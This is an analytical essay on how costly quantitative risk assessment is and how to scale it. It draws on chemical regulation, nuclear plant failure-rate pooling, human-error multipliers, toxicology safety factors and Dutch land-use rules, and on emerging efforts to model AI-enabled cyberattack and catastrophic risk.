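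In 2016 Congress set deadlines for the EPA under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The agency has three years to complete each full risk evaluation of an existing chemical, with a possible six-month extension, and it had to have at least 20 evaluations under way by the end of 2019. GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing chemicals, partly because of poor workforce planning.

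Even if the EPA met its deadlines and finished 20 evaluations every three years, it would need 6,300 years to cover the 42,000 chemicals in active use. Most of them probably don't need a full evaluation, but someone has to find out which ones do. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, where the IRIS staff worked, as part of wider staff cuts.

### Computer security

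In 1979 the US National Bureau of Standards published FIPS 65, a guideline that showed federal agencies how to put a price on risks to their computer systems. The analyst lists the harmful events that could affect each file or application. For each event *i*, the analyst estimates the loss *I*ᵢ and the number of occurrences per year *F*ᵢ, then adds up the products:

annual loss expectancy = *I*₁*F*₁ + *I*₂*F*₂ + … + *I*ₙ*F*ₙ.

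This repeats the solvent tank calculation across an organisation. FIPS 65 required only order-of-magnitude estimates, so each one was quick to make.

The difficulty was the number of events to assess. An agency with 200 files, each of which could suffer four kinds of damage from 15 causes, would have 12,000 events. At five minutes each, assessing them would take one person 1,000 hours, or about six months of work, and some of the answers would change whenever the agency installed a new system.

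In *How Much Is Enough?* (2000), Kevin Soo Hoo, then a researcher at Stanford University, examined why organisations had abandoned such methods. He blamed the attempt to cover every combination of asset, threat and weakness, which produced too many scenarios to finish assessing. He also criticised analysts for using single figures where the true values were very uncertain, and for relying on incident and loss data that were scarce in 1979 and still scarce in 2000.

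The shortage of data was probably the more serious problem. An analyst can shorten the list by grouping similar events, and Soo Hoo's own proposal worked at a coarser level. But each group still needs a frequency and a cost, which nobody can look up if victims don't report their losses. Outside review and litigation can explain little of this failure, because the agencies were assessing their own systems. Soo Hoo's account is one researcher's diagnosis and lacks the budgets and dates of an audit, so it doesn't establish how much each cause contributed.

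### Artificial intelligence

AI developers are expected to model risks before anyone has agreed on a method. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. The Code calls for them to use "state of the art" methods to model each systemic risk and estimate its size. Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define these methods and that researchers disagree about what they are. California's SB 53 and the commitments that 16 developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 also leave most of the details unspecified.

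Nuclear regulators went in the opposite order. Bartel recounts that the NRC's 1995 policy statement, issued twenty years after the final version of Rasmussen's study, called for more use of probabilistic assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. By then the agency could draw on many plant studies and a long operating record.

It is also unclear how many AI hazards a company would have to model. The Code lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI systems; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for others. If each of the four needed ten scenarios, and each scenario needed as many judgements as the ransomware model, a panel would have to make 36,000 estimates. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of potential and observed risks, has far more entries, though many of them overlap.

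Jackson and colleagues conclude that current methods can't handle so many interacting variables, let alone adjust the probabilities as conditions change. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail. That is much harder for a general-purpose AI system, because people use it in situations its developers did not foresee.

Some of the obstacles are already institutional, although the record of delays is still short. Jackson and colleagues argue that progress will also require independent evaluation, rules about what companies disclose, and institutions that can maintain risk models over time. If every developer builds its own ransomware model, the same few experts will have to answer much the same questions for each developer.

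### Whether the cost is worth paying

Defenders of quantitative assessment reply that it costs little compared with the losses it could help prevent. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, or 250 times as much as Rasmussen's study. Leaving inflation aside, a $4 million study pays for itself if it lowers the chance of one such accident by 0.4 percentage points. But a study can lower that chance only if people act on its results. Rasmussen's team drew attention to small leaks in 1975, but this did not prevent the accident four years later.

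This argument is also stronger when the constraint is money than when it is staff. A study may be worth far more than it costs and still have to wait because the analysts who could do it are busy with equally valuable work. The NRC's staff raised this objection in 2011. A larger budget would not have fixed the shortage quickly, since risk analysts take years to train.

Defenders also reply that nuclear risk assessment did spread. In 1988 the NRC required American operators to examine every plant for vulnerability to severe accidents, and they submitted 75 studies covering 108 reactors. Operators and regulators have since used the results to change equipment, maintenance and emergency procedures. The NRC reports that pumps and other components now fail less often and that events that could start an accident happen less often, and it partly credits the use of risk assessment.

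The reactor risk assessments that became common cover less than the ones that attracted attention. Most stop at core damage or the release of radioactive material, and treat one reactor at a time. This narrower scope creates work of its own, because operators and the NRC must keep checking that the missing parts would not change a decision. A 2003 study for the NRC's advisory committee raised the question of whether this checking takes more or less work than a full assessment.

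Reactors are also an unusually favourable case. There were only about a hundred in the United States, most designs had much in common, and each plant had an owner who could pay for a study and use it for decades. Because the designs were similar, the NRC could later maintain standardised plant models. A regulator responsible for 42,000 chemicals, many made by several companies, has none of these advantages, and neither does a regulator overseeing AI systems that developers replace within months.

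The NRC did not give every safety question a full study. The Pacific Northwest Laboratory developed a method to help the agency compare many reactor safety issues and decide which ones deserved more resources. Each estimate was meant to take two staff-weeks. Assuming 50 working weeks in a year, the labour that went into the *Reactor Safety Study* would have been enough for 1,750 such estimates.

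## Assessing fewer hazards in full

The Pacific Northwest Laboratory's two-week estimates let the NRC put a little effort into most safety issues and a lot into a few. Risk assessors have developed several versions of this idea. They dismiss minor hazards early, model a few representative scenarios, accept rougher answers, or ask experts to estimate the total risk without a model.

### Screening

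Screening uses a quick, deliberately pessimistic estimate to decide which hazards get a full assessment. The analyst assumes an unfavourable value wherever the true one is unknown, calculates an upper bound on the risk, and compares that bound with a cut-off. If the bound is below the cut-off, the work stops, because the true risk should be lower still. Otherwise, the hazard moves to the next tier for a more careful assessment. It may still turn out to be harmless, since the pessimistic assumptions could account for the high bound.

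Toxicologists screen chemicals that people swallow in tiny amounts using the threshold of toxicological concern. This is a daily intake so low that a chemical is unlikely to do harm even if nobody has tested it. They derived the main limits from animal studies of about 600 chemicals, which they sorted into three classes by chemical structure. In the class they expected to be most toxic, 95% of the chemicals had no observed effect at 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. For a person who weighs 60 kilograms, with a safety factor of 100, the limit is

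0.15 mg × 60 ÷ 100 = 0.09 mg, or 90 micrograms a day.

The limits for the other two classes are 540 and 1,800 micrograms.

Suppose a manufacturer finds a residue in its food packaging. The analyst first checks that the method applies, because it excludes metals, proteins, substances that build up in the body and some very potent carcinogens. Next, the analyst looks for chemical structures that suggest damage to DNA, for which the limit is 0.15 micrograms a day. If there are none, the residue gets the limit for its class, say 90 micrograms a day. If the packaging around a kilogram of food contains 200 micrograms of the residue, the analyst makes the pessimistic assumption that all of it passes into the food and that someone eats a kilogram of this food every day. The intake is then 200 micrograms a day, which is above the limit, so the residue moves up a tier.

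The next tier can still be cheap. A laboratory might measure how much of the residue gets into the food. If only a tenth does, the intake falls to 20 micrograms, which is below the limit, and the assessment ends. Assessors need toxicity data on this particular chemical only if the refined intake estimate is still above the limit.

For a problem as large as the EPA's, screening has to eliminate nearly all the candidates. If the agency dismissed 95% of the 42,000 chemicals in active use, 2,100 would remain, and evaluating them in full would take 315 years at a rate of 20 every three years. To finish in 30 years, it would have to dismiss 99.5%.

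Dismissed hazards can also add up. Suppose a regulator dismisses any hazard with less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a fatal accident. If 1,000 hazards each fall just under the cut-off, together they could cause almost one accident in 1,000 years, a risk the regulator would never have dismissed from a single hazard. The true total is probably much lower, because the individual figures are pessimistic upper bounds. If the true risks average a hundredth of those bounds, the total is about one in 100,000 a year. But the regulator won't know this without assessing a sample of the dismissed hazards more carefully.

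A safer procedure is to set a limit on the total risk from all dismissed hazards, then divide it among them. If the regulator will accept one accident in 100,000 years from everything it dismisses, and expects to dismiss 1,000 hazards, the cut-off for each should be one accident in 100 million years. With this lower cut-off, more hazards need a full assessment.

AI companies do something similar when they test a model for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards only if it exceeds a threshold. Murray and colleagues object that such tests measure capability instead of risk, and that testing capabilities in isolation misses what an attacker could do by combining them. The limits for chemicals also have a better foundation, because toxicologists could look at hundreds of chemicals with known effects, while AI evaluators have no comparable collection of capabilities with known harms.

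### Choosing representative scenarios

Screening requires a list of hazards, and an analyst can make a list of AI-assisted cyberattacks almost as long as they like. Murray and colleagues sorted attacks by who carries them out, what they target and how. They used a five-level scale for attackers, from hobbyists to the most capable states. They grouped the sectors in official American and British lists of critical infrastructure into four kinds of target: organisations with money or valuable data, targets of espionage, facilities that depend on industrial control systems, and transport and emergency services. For the types of attack, they started with a published list based on real incidents. Some entries, such as phishing, described only one step of an attack, so the team worked out complete attacks with help from cybersecurity experts.

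The team combined attackers with targets, then combined those pairs with types of attack. They reduced the list with four rules:

- favour attacks that have been common in the past;
- remove unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure;
- keep only scenarios in which AI should give the attacker a real advantage;
- remove near-duplicates.

Nine scenarios remained, ranging from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by a state. Two pairs differ only in the size of the target, which let the team examine whether AI helps the same attackers take on better-defended victims.

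These rules are reasonable, but they limit what we can conclude from the results. Favouring attacks that were common before AI makes it less likely that attacks only AI makes possible will be selected. None of the nine scenarios is aimed at transport or emergency services. The team found that the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but they had chosen scenarios where they expected an increase, so the finding provides little evidence about the scenarios they left out.

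Within each model, the team skipped probabilities that were already at least 85% without AI, because AI could not raise them much. Raising a step's chance of success from 85% to 100% makes the whole attack at most 1.18 times as likely to succeed, while raising it from 20% to 100% makes the attack five times as likely.

As with screening, small omissions can add up. If an attack has four steps that each succeed 85% of the time, the chance that all four succeed is only 52%, so an AI system that made all four certain would nearly double the attack's chance of success. The 85% rule also ignores the possibility that AI makes a step less likely to succeed. If defenders used AI to reduce one of these steps from 85% to 40%, the attack would become less than half as likely to succeed, and a model that holds the step at 85% would not show this drop.

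Jackson and colleagues are concerned that totals over selected scenarios may be only lower bounds on risk. They conclude that such totals can still help analysts find the main routes to harm or compare safeguards, but are less suitable for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough, because that decision requires an upper bound. There is also no objective test of when a set of scenarios is large enough, even in cybersecurity, where catalogues of attacks are fairly mature.

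The total for the included scenarios is a lower bound on the true losses only if the estimates for those scenarios aren't too high. If nine scenarios account for 60% of the true losses and the experts overestimate each by a factor of two, the total comes to 120% of the true losses. An analyst who has left out some scenarios and may have overestimated others doesn't know whether the total is too low or too high.

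### Coarser answers

An institution can cover more hazards if it accepts a less precise estimate of each. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose that assessors place each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, with the likelihood bands a factor of ten apart. They argue that AI has too short a history to support exact probabilities, especially for rare disasters. To find the risks, assessors work systematically through what the AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. This search should leave fewer gaps than a short list of familiar attacks.

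Bands with numerical limits are more informative than the adjectives in a risk matrix, because an analyst can add them up. If twenty risks each have between a one-in-10,000 and a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring per year, their combined frequency is between 0.002 and 0.02 a year. But the uncertainty grows when the analyst multiplies bands. If one of these risks would cost between $10 million and $100 million, its expected loss is between $1,000 and $100,000 a year. Bands can also hide changes. A safeguard that halves a risk will usually leave it in the same band, and a risk that doubles every year can take more than three years to leave its band.

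Saeri, Graham and colleagues covered a broader range of risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late 2025 they ran a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 categories of AI risk, from loss of privacy to weapons. For each category they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming governments and companies carry on as before, and once assuming they adopt practical, cost-effective safeguards. An expert who rated all 24 categories would have given 48 distributions, about as many as the 50 estimates each expert gave per round for the ransomware model alone.

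The study counted an outcome as a catastrophe if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10% chance of causing one without new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to about 12% with safeguards. No category was below 5%, so a regulator could not use these ratings to dismiss any of them. The ratings are also little help in choosing among the most serious risks, because the average severity scores of the top five categories were between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5.

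The study's breadth limited its detail. The category for weapons and cyberattacks includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone attacker with an off-the-shelf AI tool, though the two need different defences. Saeri and colleagues accepted such broad categories because finer ones would have "multiplied expert burden" beyond what three rounds could sustain. They also described the safeguards only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The severity scale had a gap because a loss of $50 billion was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

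The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of the catastrophes would happen, and it can't be calculated from their answers because it depends on how strongly the outcomes are correlated. If 18 catastrophes each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 85% if they are independent, but only 10% if they would all happen together or not at all. Saeri and colleagues think the outcomes are probably correlated, but the experts weren't asked how strongly.

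Broad questions did not make experts much easier to recruit. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey, about the same rate as in the ransomware study. The team also recruited through a public form and professional networks, which brought the total to 272 respondents. Experts rated only the categories they knew, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters.

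Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a category across it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, adds that most established frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years intolerable. Comparing estimates with that threshold requires more accuracy than ranking them does. The experts were specialists in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do.

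### Asking for the total directly

The experts in the Delphi study judged outcomes without a model of the steps that lead to them. An analyst could use the same approach for one hazard by asking cybersecurity experts how much damage criminals will do in a year with a new AI system. In the ransomware study, this would have replaced ten parameters with one and reduced the number of estimates from 900 to 90.

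Critics of detailed models expect experts' direct estimates of the total to be more accurate as well as cheaper. An expert who has studied a new AI system knows more about it than its scores on two benchmarks show. Experts can also consider reactions that a simple chain of multiplications leaves out. For example, a profitable attack attracts more criminals, victims spend more on defence as their losses grow, and criminals run out of easy targets. If one of these reactions would change the total by a factor of several, leaving it out adds more error than careful answers to ten narrow questions can remove.

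Defenders of detailed models reply that a broad question leaves experts to do all the modelling in their heads. Two experts asked for a total may picture different attackers and victims, so the analyst can't tell whether they disagree about the facts or are answering different questions. A model also shows which step of an attack is most worth blocking. Experts could instead say what they think drives the total, but their explanations would be harder to compare.

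The critics have a good response to the first point. If experts agree on every parameter but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the parameters. The organisers chose how to combine them, so readers can't see this disagreement if the report gives only the calculated total.

Whether splitting a question improves accuracy depends partly on how the errors combine. Suppose that a risk is the product of four parameters and that experts are typically wrong by a factor of two on each. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical error on a logarithmic scale grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The product is then typically wrong by a factor of 2^√4 = 4. If all the errors are in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 2⁴ = 16. For ten parameters, these factors are about 9 and 1,024. A direct guess that is typically wrong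 by a factor of five would be less accurate than the product of four independent estimates but more accurate than the product of ten.

Experiments offer some support for splitting. In 1990 Edmundson tested a program that guided people to identify the trend and the seasonal pattern in a series of figures before forecasting how it would continue. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), forecasts made with the program were significantly better than unstructured ones and about as good as those from statistical methods. But the people using it could see trends and seasons in past data, and there is no past data that shows how a future AI system will affect criminals.

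Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, studied a more relevant task, predicting what another person will decide. In April 2019 they asked 96 people in Spain whether, in the next 30 days, the British prime minister, Theresa May, would call an election, the head of Coca-Cola would announce a cannabis drink, and the tennis player Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition. Participants first estimated each event's probability directly. They then estimated how likely the person was to succeed if they acted, and the lowest chance of success at which that person would act. The researchers combined these two estimates using four formulas and measured the squared error of each forecast.

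Three of the formulas produced better forecasts than the direct answers. The fourth assumed that people always act when their chance of success exceeds their minimum and never act when it is below it. It did worse because it turned almost every pair of estimates into a forecast of 0% or 100%.

The improvement may have come mostly from avoiding extreme probabilities. One of the successful formulas can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%, whatever the participant's estimates, which limits the effect of a confident mistake. This fits the finding that the formulas tended to help the worst forecasters and harm the best. Around half of the combined forecasts were still less accurate than answering 50% every time. The participants also weren't specialists, and three events are too few to show how well the method would work elsewhere.

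When the participants estimated the probability directly again at the end, most repeated their original answer, but those who changed it became more accurate on average. This result may be more useful, because it suggests that an analyst could have experts work through the steps of an attack and then ask them for the overall probability. If their answer is far from the model's, the analyst has a reason to look for something the model leaves out.

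### Deciding where more work is worthwhile

An institution that uses these methods still has to choose which hazards to analyze further. More analysis is useful only if it could change what someone does, so the largest or most uncertain hazards are not always the best choices. Decision analysts measure this usefulness with the value of information, which is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learned something before making it.

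In the solvent tank example, the expected loss lies between $200 and $5,000 a year, with a mean of $1,490, so on present knowledge the owner should buy the $1,200 safeguard. Now suppose that a test could reveal exactly how often the detector fails. There is a 56% chance that the expected loss would turn out to be below $1,200. The owner would then do without the safeguard and be better off by $640 on average. For one year's decision, the test is worth

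0.56 × $640 ≈ $360.

The owner should pay $300 for the test but not $500. If the safeguard cost only $100 a year, the test would be worth nothing, because even the lowest possible loss is larger than that, so the owner should buy the safeguard whatever the result.

A regulator with many hazards can make this calculation for each possible study, divide the result by the study's cost and start with the study that scores highest. A moderate hazard may rank above a grave one if the case for a safeguard against it is finely balanced and everyone already agrees on what to do about the grave one. The 24 ratings in the Delphi study are not enough for this calculation, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how well particular safeguards would work or what they would cost. Their ranking shows which risks seem most dangerous, but not which are most worth studying further.

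The calculation depends on a realistic range for each uncertain parameter. If the tank's owner were convinced that the detector fails between 5% and 10% of the time, the expected loss would be between $500 and $1,000. The owner would not buy the $1,200 safeguard, and the test would seem worthless because no result within that range could change the decision. If the detector really fails half the time, the owner would have skipped the test that would have revealed it because of overconfidence in the range.

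## Standardised parameters and reusable model parts

The tank's owner could also look up how often similar detectors have failed at other sites. Assessors reuse model structures as well as numbers, such as a fault tree for a common type of pump or a list of the usual steps in a cyberattack. Reuse makes each new assessment cheaper, and assessors who start from the same figures are more likely to agree. But an error in a shared figure carries over into every assessment that relies on it.

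### How engineers pool failure rates

American nuclear plants report equipment failures to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, and Idaho National Laboratory uses the reports to estimate average failure rates for the NRC. The NRC's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (2007) covers 171 combinations of component and failure, such as a pump that does not start or a valve that does not close. If each of the 103 plants then operating had estimated all 171 rates separately, the industry would have needed 17,613 estimates.

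Analysts count how often a component failed and how often it had to work, which engineers call the number of demands. In an update with the same title, Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) report that air-operated valves failed to open 50 times in 165,942 demands between 2006 and 2020. Before dividing, they add half a failure and one demand:

50.5 ÷ 165,943 ≈ 0.0003, or about 300 failures per million demands.

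The addition makes almost no difference here, but it prevents an estimate of zero for components that have never failed. For example, turbine bypass valves closed on all 2,367 demands, and the same rule estimates their failure rate at about 210 per million demands.

This calculation treats every valve as equally reliable. To allow for differences between plants, analysts use empirical Bayes. They assume that each plant has its own failure probability and find the spread of probabilities that best explains the plants' records. Air-operated valves failed to close 27 times in the same number of demands. For this failure, Ma and colleagues used empirical Bayes to estimate an average of 189 per million, with a 90% range from about 2 to 664. For failure to open, they used the pooled total, and the range is only 237 to 378. They use the pooled total when empirical Bayes gives no result or an implausibly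 wide one.

Analysts also have to decide which cases are similar enough to pool. The 2007 analysts separated pumps on standby from pumps that run regularly, and a pump's first hour of running from later hours, because the failure rates differed. Ma and colleagues stopped counting tests of relief valves and used only occasions when a plant needed the valve, since these better represent its performance in service. Both groups also had to choose how many years of data to use, because a longer period contains more failures but a shorter one is closer to current performance. The 2007 analysts mostly used five years, and Ma and colleagues used fifteen.

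The choice of period matters because old figures can stay in use for a long time. Before the 2007 tables, the NRC's plant models used failure rates that typically described equipment from around 1990, or from the 1970s and early 1980s for some components. Equipment had improved since then, so most of the rates were too high in the models of all 103 plants.

Some entries are based on very little data. Large internal leaks in valves are so rare that Ma and colleagues reused the approach from the 2007 tables. In their results for five types of valve, the rate of large internal leaks is always 2% of the rate of small ones. All five rates therefore depend on the same multiplier, though they look like separate estimates. If the true proportion were 10%, all five would be too low by a factor of five.

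### Combining pooled and local records

A plant's own record is more relevant than the pooled industry data but much shorter. To combine them, analysts express the pooled data as a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each failure probability is. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α ÷ (α + β). They then add the number of local failures to α and the number of local successes to β.

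Suppose a chemical site has a shut-off valve, and the pooled data for such valves give Beta(0.5, 499.5). The mean is 0.5 ÷ 500 = 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 demands. The site tests its valve 200 times without a failure. The new distribution is Beta(0.5, 699.5), and its mean is

0.5 ÷ 700 ≈ 0.0007.

One failure in the 200 tests would have raised the mean to 1.5 ÷ 700, or about 0.002. The local record alone would have given only a rough estimate of the failure probability, because a valve that fails once in 1,000 demands has an 82% chance of passing 200 tests in a row, and one that fails ten times as often still has a 13% chance.

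Local evidence moves the estimate further when the pooled distribution is wider. Suppose air-operated valves at one plant fail in five out of 200 demands, roughly a hundred times the industry rate. If the failures are failures to close, the wide distribution from empirical Bayes lets the estimate rise more than eightfold, from 0.00019 to 0.0016. If they are failures to open, the estimate rises by only a tenth, from 0.00030 to 0.00033, because the pooled total has the weight of 166,000 demands. An average valve would almost never fail five times in 200 demands, so the analyst should conclude that this plant doesn't belong in the pool, although this can't be seen from the formula alone.

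The laboratory originally used deliberately wide distributions for some failures, so that a plant's own record would count for more. It later dropped them because they made the calculated frequency of core damage too uncertain. Wide distributions suit an owner with good local records, which can then shift the starting estimate, but a regulator who puts the averages straight into its models needs an estimate that is already fairly precise.

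The NRC had some evidence that averages were good enough for its own purposes. Earlier studies had found that a few plants performed unusually badly, but in more recent data most of those plants performed about as well as the others. Their owners may have fixed the problems, or the plants may have had bad luck. Either way, their old records would have been a poor guide to their later performance.

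### Standard plant models and multipliers for human error

The pooled rates go into the NRC's Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, a set of event trees and fault trees that covers every operating plant. The agency began developing them in 1993. Its staff use them to judge how serious an inspection finding is, to analyse incidents that could have led to an accident, and to check the calculations of owners who want to change their licences. The models also let one analyst run the same analysis for every plant. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) used them to estimate the reliability of emergency power at 93 reactors.

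The standard models are narrower than a full assessment. In a status report from the mid-2010s, the NRC said they all covered accidents that begin inside a plant running at full power, up to the point of core damage. Staff were still developing parts for fires, earthquakes, high winds and what happens after the core is damaged.

A regulator's model is also a weaker check on an owner's model if the two share parameters, because any wrong failure rate in the shared table will be in both. The NRC suggested in 2007 that plant owners might use the pooled rates too. The two models could still differ in how they represent the dependencies between a plant's systems, which is often more important.

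Human error is harder to standardise because few plants record how often an operator gets something right. The NRC's SPAR-H method starts with a base error rate and multiplies it by eight factors for the circumstances, including the time available, stress, complexity and experience. The online reference *SPAR-H* gives the base rates as 0.01 for working out what is happening and 0.001 for carrying out a known procedure.

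Say that an operator has to diagnose a fault that is moderately complex, under high stress. Each condition has a multiplier of 2, so the error probability is

0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04.

If there is also barely enough time, the multiplier is 10 and the result would be 0.4. With three unfavourable factors, however, the analyst has to apply a correction that keeps probabilities below 1. If *P* is the product of the multipliers, 40 in this case, the corrected probability is

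0.01*P* ÷ (0.01(*P* − 1) + 1) = 0.4 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 0.29.

Under the NRC's guidance, its analysts next adjust for dependence, because an operator who has just made one mistake is more likely to make another. They then apply a lower limit to the result.

SPAR-H sets a multiplier for each level of stress, but two analysts may rate the same stress differently. If one rates it "high" (a multiplier of 2) and the other "extreme" (5), their answers differ by a factor of 2.5 before any correction. The method also treats time pressure and stress as separate influences, although one often causes the other, so an analyst may count the same difficulty twice.

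The multipliers were in use before the NRC's main report on the method clearly explained their origins. Boring and Blackman addressed that gap in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (2007), which traces most of the values to an older NRC handbook on human error. The newer multipliers therefore provide little independent support for the older figures. The NRC has since introduced another method, IDHEAS-ECA, in which software calculates the error probability from a more detailed account of how people detect a problem, understand it, decide, act and coordinate with other teams.

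### Safety factors for chemicals

Toxicologists have used fixed factors for even longer. Suppose rats show no harmful effect from a chemical at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The assessor divides by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, then by 10 again in case some people are more sensitive than others. This gives a limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 30 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram person.

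Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration argued for the hundredfold margin in 1954, largely as a matter of judgement. Later research offers some support for the factor of 10 that covers differences between animals and humans. Larger animals generally clear chemicals from their bodies more slowly for their weight, and a common rule makes the difference proportional to the fourth root of body weight. A 70-kilogram person weighs 280 times as much as a 250-gram rat, so the rule gives a factor of about 4. European guidance multiplies this by 2.5 for other differences between species, which gives 10. For a mouse, the rule gives about 7 and the same multiplication gives 17.5, so a standard factor of 10 may be too small.

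For the second factor of ten, which covers differences between people, toxicologists have studied how people vary in their response to medicines. In 1993 the British toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed splitting both factors of ten into one part for how much of a chemical reaches the affected organ and another for how strongly the organ reacts. The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme adopted a version in which the factor for differences between people is 3.16 × 3.16, or about 10. Measurements suggest this factor covers most healthy adults, but it can fall short for newborn babies and people who lack a particular enzyme.

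An assessor with better data can then replace one part of the standard factor. If measurements show that people accumulate only twice as much of a chemical as rats do, the 4 in the first factor becomes 2. The total falls from 100 to 2 × 2.5 × 10 = 50, and the limit rises to 1 milligram per kilogram. Nuclear engineers similarly use a standard value until they have local evidence to replace it. However, the resulting limit can't replace a quantitative risk assessment, because a regulator can't use it to work out how many people would become ill at twice the dose.

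### Teams that assess the same plant

European researchers have tested how much analysts disagree when they choose their own data and methods. In the late 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had teams from several countries assess the same ammonia storage site. The ASSURANCE project repeated the exercise between 1998 and 2001 with seven teams and another ammonia facility. In both exercises, estimates for the same plant differed by orders of magnitude. The teams made different assumptions about how often equipment fails, how much ammonia would escape and how the gas would spread.

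Differences of this size matter most when land-use rules depend on the calculated risk. In the Netherlands, a 2004 decree set a limit for places such as homes, where someone who stayed permanently should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying in an accident at a nearby hazardous site. If one analyst calculated an annual chance of one in ten million and another calculated one in 100,000, houses allowed under the first estimate would be forbidden under the second. A developer or site owner would also have a reason to look for an analyst whose method gave the result they wanted.

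Dutch authorities therefore prescribed the method. Analysts must use the program SAFETI-NL and follow a manual that specifies the accidents to model and their frequencies. For an ordinary pressure vessel, the manual gives a frequency of 0.5 per million years for losing the whole contents at once, another 0.5 per million for losing them within ten minutes, and 10 per million for a leak through a small hole. Some filling stations selling liquefied petroleum gas did not need a calculation because the regulations contained a table of safety distances for them. A new environmental act replaced the decree in January 2024 but kept a prescribed calculation.

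Standardisation makes assessments quicker to produce and review. Regulators no longer have to argue about each failure rate, and they can compare two sites knowing that a difference in estimated risk doesn't come from the analysts' software. Neighbours and companies can also predict how the authorities will treat them.

Critics object that an owner who inspects vessels twice as often as a careless competitor is assigned the same failure frequency. Storing less or moving a tank lowers the calculated risk, but better maintenance has little effect on it. Some of the frequencies also come from decades-old data on equipment that differs from what modern sites use. Nuclear analysts can correct a poor average using the plant's own record, but the Dutch rules restrict such corrections so that results stay uniform.

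Standard values can differ between countries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses two to six catastrophic failures per million vessel-years for pressure vessels. In the Dutch manual, the frequencies of the two largest releases add up to one per million vessel-years. The definitions don't match exactly, but British vessels are unlikely to fail several times as often as Dutch ones. At least one set of values is probably wrong, and analysts who must all use the same set can't discover this by comparing their results. The error also won't shrink when a government adds up many assessments, whereas independent mistakes by each analyst would partly cancel out.

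### Maps from benchmark scores to risk

AI risk modellers have begun to build shared parts of their own. One is a map from benchmark scores to risk-model parameters, like the one the ransomware panel produced. Analysts can use it to look up parameter values for a new AI system. In March 2025, Malcolm Murray and co-authors proposed such a map for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Later that year, Murray and colleagues included the idea in their general methodology, partly because it simplifies future estimates.

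Few benchmarks are suitable for this. For the nine cyber models, Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen and used two, Cybench and BountyBench (a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities). They wanted realistic tasks that existing AI systems could not solve, with fixed scoring and a clear order of difficulty. They rejected most of the others for using multiple-choice questions or relying on a language model to grade the answers.

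Even the two benchmarks the team chose are imperfect measures. The team ranked Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, but a task can take a long time because it is tedious rather than hard. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and checked part of the result with an expert. More importantly, neither benchmark tests whether an AI system can deceive an employee. The risk models include phishing attacks, so the team had to assume that skill at hacking exercises is some guide to skill at manipulating people. If that assumption is wrong, the error affects every risk model with a step that involves manipulating people.

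As with the ransomware estimates, a map stops being useful once AI systems can solve its hardest task, which may happen soon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60% later the same year.

### Shared steps, losses and baselines

A map is more useful if models share the same steps. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that supplied the steps for the cyber models, divides attacks into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access, stealing passwords and extracting data. Because all nine models use these tactics, Murray and colleagues could compare the models. They found that AI helped most with initial access, running malicious code and the final damaging step, although how much it helped varied widely between scenarios.

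Researchers who choose another list lose this advantage. In another 2025 study, Rodriguez and co-authors divided attacks into the steps of Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and drew on more than 12,000 real incidents. They looked for steps that take at least 10% of an attack's resources and measured how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. Nobody can compare their results step by step with those of the nine models, which use a different list and estimate probabilities rather than costs.

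Even with a common list of tactics, the assessor still has many judgements to make. Murray and colleagues include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. They sometimes treat reconnaissance as certain to succeed, because an attacker who can't find a target never begins, and account for those failures by lowering the number of attempts. Reducing both the number of attempts and the probability of success would count the same failures twice.

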